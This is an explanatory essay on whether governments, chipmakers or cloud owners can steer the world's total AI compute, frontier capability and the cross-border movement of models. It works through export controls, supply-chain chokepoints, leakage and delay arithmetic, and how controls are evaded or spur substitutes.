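# Can anyone steer the world's total AI compute, AI capability and the movement of models across borders?

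## What the aggregate quantities are and what steering them would mean

Three aggregate quantities describe artificial intelligence (AI) across the whole world, rather than in one firm or state: the computing power available to build and run it, the capability of existing systems, and the movement of those systems between countries. Governments already act on these quantities by requiring licences for chip exports, subsidising computing for some projects, and imposing duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. It is less clear whether such measures change the world figures or mostly change how they are distributed among firms and countries.

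Steering an aggregate quantity means changing it in an intended direction, after accounting for how others respond. An actor can influence a quantity without steering it. In 2023 the computing capacity that chip companies added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, dates the surge to the period after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and says Nvidia's new H100 chip led it. A few companies' products thus greatly increased the world total, but the companies were steering only if they were aiming to change that total. Below, a lever is any action an actor could take that might change an aggregate quantity, such as a licence rule, a subsidy or a pause in training.

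### Computing power and who controls it

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, many chips process a large body of text or other data, often for weeks, and adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, also requires chips for as long as people use the model. "Compute" usually means the computing power of the specialised chips used for both training and inference.

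Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the release price of the H100 at $34,000 and the power draw of an AI chip at full load at around 1,000 watts, about the same as a microwave oven; the largest projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one H100, before adding them up. The world had about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

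The supply chain begins with chip designers, chiefly Nvidia but also Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Most of them send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly every leading AI chip. TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory, mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers control it and others cannot easily replace them. Most of the finished chips go to large cloud companies, which use some and rent out the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models.

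The US government influences this chain through export controls, which require a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to certain foreign users. Since October 2022 it has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips bound for China, and several allies join it in controlling exports of chipmaking machines. Those rules restrict China's access to these chips, but the Chinese government can support a domestic industry, and Huawei's Ascend chips already come from a separate manufacturing chain. Importing states make no leading chips, but they decide whose chips to buy and on what terms foreign companies may build data centres in their territory.

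### Capability, and models that cross borders

Capability is harder to put into a single number, and the word covers two things. Frontier capability is what the best AI system at a given time can do, even if only its developer can use it. Deployed capability is the AI ability in use, which depends on release, price, computing capacity and adoption. The two can change at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At that pace, an older ability can spread widely even in a year when the best system hardly improves.

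AI capability depends only partly on compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used to train leading systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and that in many fields a model's performance on its training objective improves predictably as compute grows. They also warn that scientific progress keeps lowering the compute needed for any given ability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold with superhuman accuracy, used about a hundredth as much training compute as models like GPT-4. If a government somehow held the world's stock of chips constant, capability would therefore still rise, but more slowly.

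Cross-border model flow covers every way a model or its abilities reach another country. A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive outputs. Stanford HAI counted 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in this group. A developer can also publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Others can steal the weights or use distillation, which trains another model on the first model's outputs and transfers some of its abilities without the weights. A developer can close a customer's API account but cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. The routes also have no common unit, so adding downloads to API customers would not give a meaningful total.

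Developers can use chips in another country without importing them. Through this remote access, a developer can train a model in a rented data centre abroad and bring home only the weights.

### Measuring, totals, holders and growth

Proposals to control compute often conflate four tasks: measuring how much there is, changing the total, changing who holds it, and changing how fast it grows. An actor may be able to do only one of them.

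Measuring these quantities doesn't by itself change them, but most ways of steering them depend on it. Heim and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments could require cloud providers to monitor large-scale compute use. Measured growth also depends on the unit chosen. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for "agentic" inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The rates differ for the same hardware because agentic inference depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

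Changing the world's total AI compute means causing more or fewer chips to exist than otherwise would. Export controls directly affect who holds the chips. A chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in China can go to a buyer elsewhere, and very probably will while demand exceeds supply, as it did throughout 2025. Smuggling moves existing chips into China without adding to the world's stock. Export controls change the total only indirectly, if lost sales lead suppliers to expand less or if the excluded buyer builds factories it would not otherwise have built.

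"Holding" compute can mean at least three things: hosting the chips, owning them or using them. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute of the years since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned around 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. These figures are close but measure different things, since a Microsoft data centre in Europe counts towards the company share and not the national one. Use is different again, because Chinese customers rent data centres abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave those out and cover only chips physically moved into China. A statement that China "has" a certain amount of compute is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended. For similar reasons, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats how much compute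 exists and who owns it as separate questions, with a database for each.

Growth is a different target from the total, and over several years it can matter more. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute would have grown 3.3-fold a year, the average Stanford HAI gives for the period since 2022, and some measure lowers this to 2.6-fold. The stock would be about a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been after one year and about half the size after three, even if no existing chips were switched off. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility that a government or an alliance of governments could target growth by buying a large reserve of compute and using it to adjust how much is available to everyone else, but they do not work this out in detail.

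### Sums, maxima and weakest efforts

Who can change an aggregate quantity depends on how individual efforts combine to produce it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases: the outcome may depend on the sum of all efforts, on the best single effort, or on the weakest. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, used this distinction in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) to explain why countries succeed or fail in supplying global public goods. These goods benefit every country whether or not it has paid, and one country's use does not diminish them. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), Barrett called the three kinds aggregate efforts, single best efforts and weakest links.

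Greenhouse gas emissions are his standard example of a sum, because only the total reduction matters, wherever the cuts are made. Knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine depended on the best effort, because once American researchers had found it, the whole world could use it. Deflecting an asteroid would be similar, and *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, argues that a single country would have reason enough to pay for the entire mission. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the work of every other country would have been undone.

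Barrett's chapter covers diseases, pollution, peacekeeping and similar topics, but not AI. The discussion below applies his scheme to AI by analogy.

World compute is the sum of what all holders have, so each holder can change the total by at most its own share, and the others can offset that change. Barrett describes this happening with pollution. When some countries cut emissions, their industries' costs rise, production shifts to countries that have not made cuts, and emissions rise there. He calls this trade leakage. For compute, leakage is the share of one actor's cut that others make up.

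Frontier capability is a maximum, set by the best system that exists, so one developer can raise it alone by building a better one. If the leading developer stops, the frontier stands still only until another developer catches up. The time this takes is called the follower lag. If a follower is six months behind a leader that pauses for two years, and the follower keeps its pace, the frontier stalls for six months and then advances under new leadership. The stall could be longer, because followers often learn from the leader's published work and distil its models, and they would lose that help. It could also be shorter, if the follower picked up the chips, staff and customers that the leader had given up. Holding the frontier down therefore requires every developer near it to take part, and the result depends on whichever of them holds back least.

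Keeping a model contained depends from the start on whoever guards it least well. If ten organisations hold copies of a model's weights and nine guard them perfectly, a release by the tenth still makes the model available to anyone. Barrett's analysis of disease eradication helps show when such an arrangement can hold. If the last country gains by eliminating a disease once all the others have done so, countries need only coordinate. Otherwise they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would be better off if all acted but each does better by not acting, and some form of enforcement becomes necessary. Smallpox needed only coordination. Barrett cites benefits of about $1.35 billion a year for roughly $100 million of international spending, yet the campaign nearly failed. A developer that stands to gain users and reputation by publishing its weights looks much more like a country in the prisoners'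 dilemma.

The public goods comparison has limits. In a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objected that Barrett had overextended the framework by applying it to human rights and cloning, where people disagree about what counts as a benefit. The objection has some force for AI too. Practically everybody gains from the end of smallpox, whereas plenty of governments and firms want more compute and faster progress, and many people think the spread of open-weight models is good. The arithmetic of sums and maxima holds regardless of what anyone wants, but the claim that states would all choose restraint if they could rely on one another needs separate evidence.

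### How large a cut, and how long a delay

Two short formulas turn these distinctions into magnitudes. The first gives the proportional fall in a world total when one holder cuts back:

global change = share × cut × (1 − leakage)

Suppose a holder with 72% of the world's compute removes a quarter of it from use, and others make up 20% of the loss (20% leakage). The total falls by 0.72 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 14.4%. The 72% is Epoch AI's figure for the share of compute located in the United States; the cut and the leakage are invented. With no leakage, the total would fall by 18%. With 100% leakage, the cut has no effect on the total, and above 100% it increases the total. If alarmed rivals overbuild and leakage reaches 120%, for example, the world ends up with 3.6% more compute than before. Leakage can also be negative, if others follow the example and make cuts too.

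So the result depends largely on leakage, which varies with where in the supply chain the cut is made. Memory was probably the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and most large AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. If one country's companies had stopped buying then, others would have taken the chips, and leakage would have been close to complete. A cut in TSMC's output would have been much harder to replace, at least for some years. Leakage can also grow over time, because a shortfall that nobody can fill in the first year may lead companies to build new factories by the fifth.

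The second formula converts a one-off cut into a delay. A stock that grows by a factor g each year multiplies by g^t over t years. If a cut leaves only a fraction f of it, the stock is back at its old level when f × g^t = 1, and solving for t gives:

delay in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Halving a stock that grows 3.3-fold a year therefore costs ln(2)/ln(3.3), or 0.58 of a year, which is about seven months. The table works this out for three sizes of cut, at the average growth rate since 2022 and at the slower rate that Epoch AI reports for the latest year.

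| One-off cut in world compute | Delay at 3.3-fold yearly growth | Delay at 2.6-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 1.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 90% | 23 months | 29 months |

The top row is the American example. Taking a quarter of the compute in the United States out of use would be an extraordinary act of policy, and on these assumptions it would set world compute back by about seven weeks. Even losing nine chips in ten would set it back by only around two years. The formula assumes that growth then resumes at its old rate. The delay would be longer if the cut also destroyed factories, and shorter if it set off a crash building programme. A delay in compute also doesn't translate directly into an equal delay in capability, because algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

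### Four views

Disagreements about whether anyone can steer these quantities are mainly about leakage, how far followers lag behind, and the prospects of agreement. Some people think that whoever controls the chokepoints of the chip supply chain can steer, because nobody else can soon replace what they withhold. Others think that any effect the controls have fades, because buyers find ways around them and the controls themselves speed up the development of substitutes. A bleaker view is that competition leaves no one in charge, because there is no authority above states, a condition international relations theorists call anarchy, and a state that holds back alone expects only to fall behind. The last view is that the leading powers could steer together, because so much of the world's compute and so many of its best models are within their reach, provided that each could check whether the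 others were keeping to the agreement.

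## The view that whoever controls the chip supply chain can steer

AI development takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and it produces a trained model. A government that wants to influence the process needs some control over at least one of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest to control, because it has properties that make control feasible and that the other inputs mostly lack. The paper's nineteen authors, who include staff of OpenAI and several universities, prescribe no specific policy and disagree widely about which controls would be desirable.

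### Why compute and not the other inputs

The argument rests on the premise that the most capable models need a lot of compute. As described earlier, training compute doubled about every six months, whereas the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, according to Sastry and colleagues. Developers made up the difference by paying for larger clusters of chips. The groups that first replicated GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. If the premise holds, a developer with good ideas but few chips stays behind the frontier.

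Compute on this scale is also detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and at the same rate 100,000 would draw nearly 130 megawatts. The data centres can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal what its computers are doing.

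Chips are excludable because whoever has one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also quantifiable because officials can count them and look up their speed and memory. By contrast, anyone who obtains a copy of data or an algorithm can easily make another. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Finally, a handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips, and newcomers cannot quickly add supply. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

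| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Few organisations can build a frontier model, which is why the last row lists "high". Once copies exist, however, they are hard to find and count, and running one may take only a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to act earlier, during training, which still requires large data centres. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

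They expect control of compute to help governments in three ways: seeing who is developing what, allocating resources between projects, and enforcing rules. Under allocation they list "changing the overall pace of AI progress", which comes closest to steering an aggregate quantity. Of the four properties, detectability and quantifiability help with measurement, and excludability helps a government decide who gets to use the chips. Steering the world total depends mainly on the fourth, concentration, because it determines whether anyone else can make what one supplier withholds. In the earlier formula, calling a stage of the chain concentrated means predicting that leakage there will be low.

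### The chain, stage by stage

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and the company has never shipped one to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first such sale at the last minute in 2019. Chinese manufacturers turned to ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and now run an estimated 300 or more.

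Customers who already have ASML's machines still depend on it for maintenance, software updates and spare parts, all of which it can withhold. Without maintenance, the yields of Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would take longer to have an effect, at least in memory chips, where two Chinese companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

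Chip fabrication has become more concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), and then to 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung follows with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. These shares understate TSMC's position in AI because they cover simple chips as well as advanced ones. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract production at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. If TSMC withheld wafers, its customers would have almost no other supplier. TSMC's own 3- and 5-nanometre lines are already full, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

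Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor, and their ranking is changing fast. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (rounded). SK Hynix had held 58% one quarter earlier. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix by the third quarter. These shifts suggest that a supplier that refused to sell on its own would lose customers to the other two, so only a joint refusal would create a lasting shortage. The obvious candidate for a fourth supplier is China's CXMT, which has 9% of the market for ordinary memory. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*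 (2026) cites a forecast that CXMT's share could fall as the Korean companies ship their newest high-bandwidth memory.

Among chip designers, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, at more than 90%. That figure leaves out the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Google's alone are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. A designer can refuse to sell to particular buyers, and the US government can order Nvidia to do so because it is an American company.

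Data centre owners are the last link in the supply chain, and they can refuse to rent out computing time. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns about a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI's newsletter gives the five companies' share as about two-thirds.

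### Why hubs give states power

Two theories of international political economy explain how a position in a supply chain becomes political power. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international relations, distinguished relational power, the ability to make another state do something, from structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done" (*States and Markets*, 1988, reproduced by Gwynn in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She located structural power in four structures: security, production, credit and knowledge. Many of her contemporaries thought the United States was in decline, but she replied that it still held structural power and had perhaps only changed its mind about how to use it. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) proposes compute as a fifth structure on which the other four increasingly depend.

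Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, build on Strange and describe the mechanism more exactly. In global networks of finance, information and production, newcomers connect to whichever firm already has the most connections because doing so is cheaper and more useful to them. After some years, most traffic passes through a few hubs. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted to replace the telex and did not intend to give governments a means of coercion.

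A state with authority over a hub can learn what others are doing from the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can direct the hub's operator. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. In finance, the United States and its allies could use both effects as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch traffic without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut off.

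The theory explains how a state can coerce another country better than it explains how a state could control the world's total compute. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as exploiting a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. A bank that loses access to SWIFT suffers, but other banks keep making payments. Likewise, a state that cuts one country off from advanced chips has used a chokepoint successfully even if all those chips go to other buyers. To lower the world total, the state would have to restrict the supply of chips to all buyers, including its own companies.

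### The conditions applied to the United States and China

The United States has direct jurisdiction over Nvidia, Micron and the big cloud companies. ASML, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are foreign, so Washington can reach them only with their governments' consent or through rules that apply American law to foreign goods made with American technology. In 2019 consent was enough to keep EUV machines out of China. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools for China. If they didn't, Washington could impose its own. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China. ASML gets a third of its revenue from China, and IO+ reports that in November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

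The United States and the Netherlands share control of lithography, and American control depends partly on Dutch cooperation. China is also making cooperation riskier. Decrees it adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so a company like ASML could be unable to obey both the sanctions and the decrees.

The American record on domestic institutions is mixed. The Commerce Department has long licensed exports and can halt a shipment of chips, but policy keeps changing. Ereli recounts that a January 2025 rule would have capped the compute going to many countries, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May. The administration later let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The panopticon effect has weaker legal support. An executive order of October 2023 required companies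 to tell the government where their large computing clusters were and how powerful they were, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States can cut others off more readily than it can see what they are doing, which is close to the reverse of the internet case. Its export laws also give it very little power over how many chips an American company buys at home.

China meets the conditions in a different part of the chain, the supply of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and precision machinery. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share. The mines and refineries are on its own territory, and its government can make exporters apply for licences that reveal who wants the material and why. China therefore has both the jurisdiction and the domestic institutions, arguably more securely than the United States does, because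 it doesn't need any ally to agree.

It is less certain that rare earths are a hub others cannot avoid. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell without any special network. Refining has few suppliers today, but other countries have ore and know in principle how to process it, so a refinery is easier to replace than an EUV machine. China's position may therefore be stronger over the next few years than over the next fifteen. China is most likely to use it to deter or punish American controls, and IO+ reports that observers expect further limits on raw materials if the MATCH Act passes. A shortage severe enough to stop production of chipmaking machines would slow the growth of world compute, but that would be steering only if Beijing wanted the slowdown and wasn't just hoping the threat would make Washington back down.

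### Owners who compete

Firms can hold these positions too. The five largest owners of AI compute seem able to set the world total together. If they jointly switched off a tenth of their compute, with no leakage, the total would fall by about 7%.

But the five companies don't act as one. If Google, which has a quarter of the world's compute, cut its chip orders by a third, it would free about 8% of new supply, assuming its share of new orders matches its share of the existing stock. While demand exceeds supply, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta would take nearly all of that. Google would fall behind its competitors, and the world total would hardly change. An agreement among the five to buy less would avoid this, but each would gain by breaking it, and competition law in most countries forbids such agreements unless a government authorises them.

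Ownership gives these companies more power over who uses compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that these two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By then chip companies had sold roughly 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Owners could in principle move a great deal of capacity towards frontier training, or away from it. But one owner's refusal need not stop a developer, because OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out that a large part of Google's compute is not available even to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it out or needs it for other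 work.

TSMC's position is different because it has no close competitor. Suppose it makes 90% of new AI chips, the world's stock would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, and TSMC cuts its AI output by a third. If nobody makes up the difference, new supply falls by 30% and the stock grows only 2.6-fold. That would slow world growth by as much as the example in the previous section assumed, which no buyer could do alone. But TSMC has strong commercial reasons to expand. It spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, and its third-quarter profit was 68.7% higher than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A government that wanted TSMC to cut output would have to compel the company or pay it.

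### What should happen if the view is right

If this view is right, a country that loses access to a chokepoint will remain short of compute for years, and smuggled or home-made chips will fill only a small part of the gap. The Chinese share, which has fallen over time to just over 5%, is consistent with this. But it would also have fallen if Chinese companies had been free to buy chips and had bought them more slowly than American companies did during the American building boom. Testing the view therefore requires an estimate of what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

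If the view is right, controls should also work better the further up the chain they apply. A restriction on lithography machines or their servicing should be harder to evade than one on finished chips, which are small, valuable and easy to resell. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China and chip output there had not fallen two years later, that would count heavily against the view. So would a lasting refusal by the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan to cooperate, since no single government has jurisdiction over the whole chain.

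The effect on total world compute is a harder test of this view. If the holders of a chokepoint can steer the total, it should grow more slowly when they restrict supply and faster when they expand it. If their controls change only each country's share, they can decide who gets compute but not how much there is.

If this view is right, developers who are short of chips will fall further behind in capability as the frontier requires more compute, unless efficiency gains make up for the shortage. The view gives the least reason to expect control over the movement of models, because it assumes that trained models are easy to copy. Withholding chips could limit how many copies of a published model a country runs at once, but it could not keep the country from having the model.

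## The view that controls are evaded and speed up substitutes

Critics of the supply-chain view mostly accept that a few firms and countries control each stage of chipmaking, but doubt that this control lasts. They expect leakage to start low after a restriction and rise each year, because buyers find routes through third countries, developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, the denied state funds substitutes, and other states start to reduce their dependence on a chokepoint once someone has used it. On this view, export controls shift compute between countries for a while and delay some developers, but don't give anyone control over the world's total compute or the frontier of AI capability.

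### Evasion through third countries

AI chips are legal to own in most countries, so a buyer in China needs only a willing intermediary elsewhere to get them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, describes purchases through front companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore. US officials say setting up such a company can take days, while exposing one may take years. When the US government blacklists a Chinese firm, its owners sometimes dissolve it and open another.

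Regulators respond more slowly than traders. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements to another 43 countries and changed its performance thresholds, because Chinese companies had been buying weaker Nvidia chips that complied with the old ones. Allies were often slow to follow American announcements, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile.

Evasion mainly affects who holds compute, because smuggled chips would have been made anyway. The number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Chinese developers can also often rent chips abroad legally.

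### Efficiency, which helps both sides

A developer that cannot get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two sources of improvement. Hardware price performance is the number of computing operations a dollar buys, which doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model performs after a given number of operations. If i is the investment in dollars, the function f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance p:

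p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions yield more from the same input each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues derive two effects from this. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, so the largest investors can also reach higher levels of performance.

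Suppose a leader has eight times as much compute as a follower, neither changes its spending, and efficiency doubles every year. Ability X requires 160 units of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for efficiency.

| Year | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 160 | 20 |
| 2 | 320 | 40 |
| 3 | 640 | 80 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 160 |

The leader reaches X after one year and the follower after four. A critic of export controls can point out that the follower got there anyway. A defender can reply that it got there three years late, when the leader already had 1,280 units and whatever new abilities came with them. Both are right about the table, but they disagree about how much an eightfold lead is worth.

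*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that a lead in compute eventually gives very little advantage. It compares a model whose training budget stays at $1,000 with one whose compute investment grows 3.6-fold a year, measuring how well each predicts text. The gap between them widens at first and then shrinks, because each further unit of compute improves prediction by less. *AI* (2026), a brief on this work from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that chip controls alone may not be enough and that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. It also acknowledges that the evidence of convergence among commercial models is still sparse.

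All three researchers then helped to qualify the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a limit, and under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate, where C is effective training compute.

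The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a task has many steps, one error ruins it, and the leader's model makes half as many errors per step as the follower's. The error rates start at 0.5% and 1%, and later fall to 0.05% and 0.1%.

| Measure | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, at first | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points |
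| Success on a 10-step task, later | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Task length with even odds of success, at first | 69 steps | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| Task length with even odds of success, later | 693 steps | 1,386 steps | 693 steps |

By the end, a user with short tasks would hardly notice the difference, but a user with long ones would find that the leader's advantage had grown. Such a lead takes a lot of training compute, since Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate requires roughly 90 times as much. They conclude that compute controls can sustain a lasting gap in abilities that have no ceiling, but only delay a rival in abilities that have one. Automating a phishing campaign probably has a ceiling, because a model that already does it reliably gains little from further improvement, though the number of targets an attacker can handle at once has no obvious limit.

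Efficiency gains may also benefit developers unequally. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, needed only 2.788 million hours of chip time, or 2,000 chips running for about 58 days. The chips were H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. But some methods help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, makes training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods compute-dependent, and a developer short of chips gains less from them. Leading developers can also keep their methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues observed that they were increasingly doing so.

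### Substitutes

A state that loses access to a supplier has reason to pay for its own, even at a price that was not worth paying before. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has used its DUV machines to make 7-nanometre AI chips for Huawei and later 5-nanometre chips. Its yield, the share of chips that work, is much lower than TSMC's. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Huawei is building a 30,000-employee research centre for chipmaking equipment and has hired many of those employees from ASML and its peers.

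A control increases the world's total compute, which means leakage above 100%, if the targeted state builds factories it would not otherwise have built and foreign suppliers sell their chips elsewhere. Chinese firms held just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so leakage on that scale had not happened by then.

It is also hard to tell how much of China's effort the controls caused. By 2025 Chinese patents were more likely to draw on Chinese science than on any other country's, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), but a growing scientific base would produce that trend even under free trade. Restrictions can also discourage innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad because the shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate.

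Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, study another substitute, open-weight models, which Chinese developers can run and adapt without a foreign company's permission. They use policy documents, a database of model releases, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, research preprints, their authors' company affiliations and US patents. Their main test covers four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They count how often developers "forked" a repository (copied it to use or change the code) in the five weeks before and after each measure. They compare language-model repositories with others, and Chinese activity with American.

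Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The Chinese rise amounts to an average of one extra copy per repository every seven weeks. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also increased their output, relative to American researchers, of papers on compressing models and running them efficiently.

Jin and colleagues identify countries crudely, assigning a fork to China if it happened in the first eighteen hours of the day and to the United States otherwise. GitHub records times in UTC, so the Chinese series includes Europe's working day and the American morning. Other factors could also explain part of the rise. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and Chinese policy had favoured open development since 2015. The comparison of papers uses counts, which would rise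 with general growth in Chinese AI research even if the topics had stayed the same. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. If the controls did cause part of the growth, they increased the movement of models across borders, because American developers and scientists also adopted the Chinese models.

### Retaliation and departure

China has repeatedly responded to American controls by restricting exports of minerals such as gallium, germanium and graphite. In August 2025 the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software, reportedly in return for easier access to minerals. Retaliation can thus undo a control. The threat of retaliation also makes allies reluctant to join the controls, since China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

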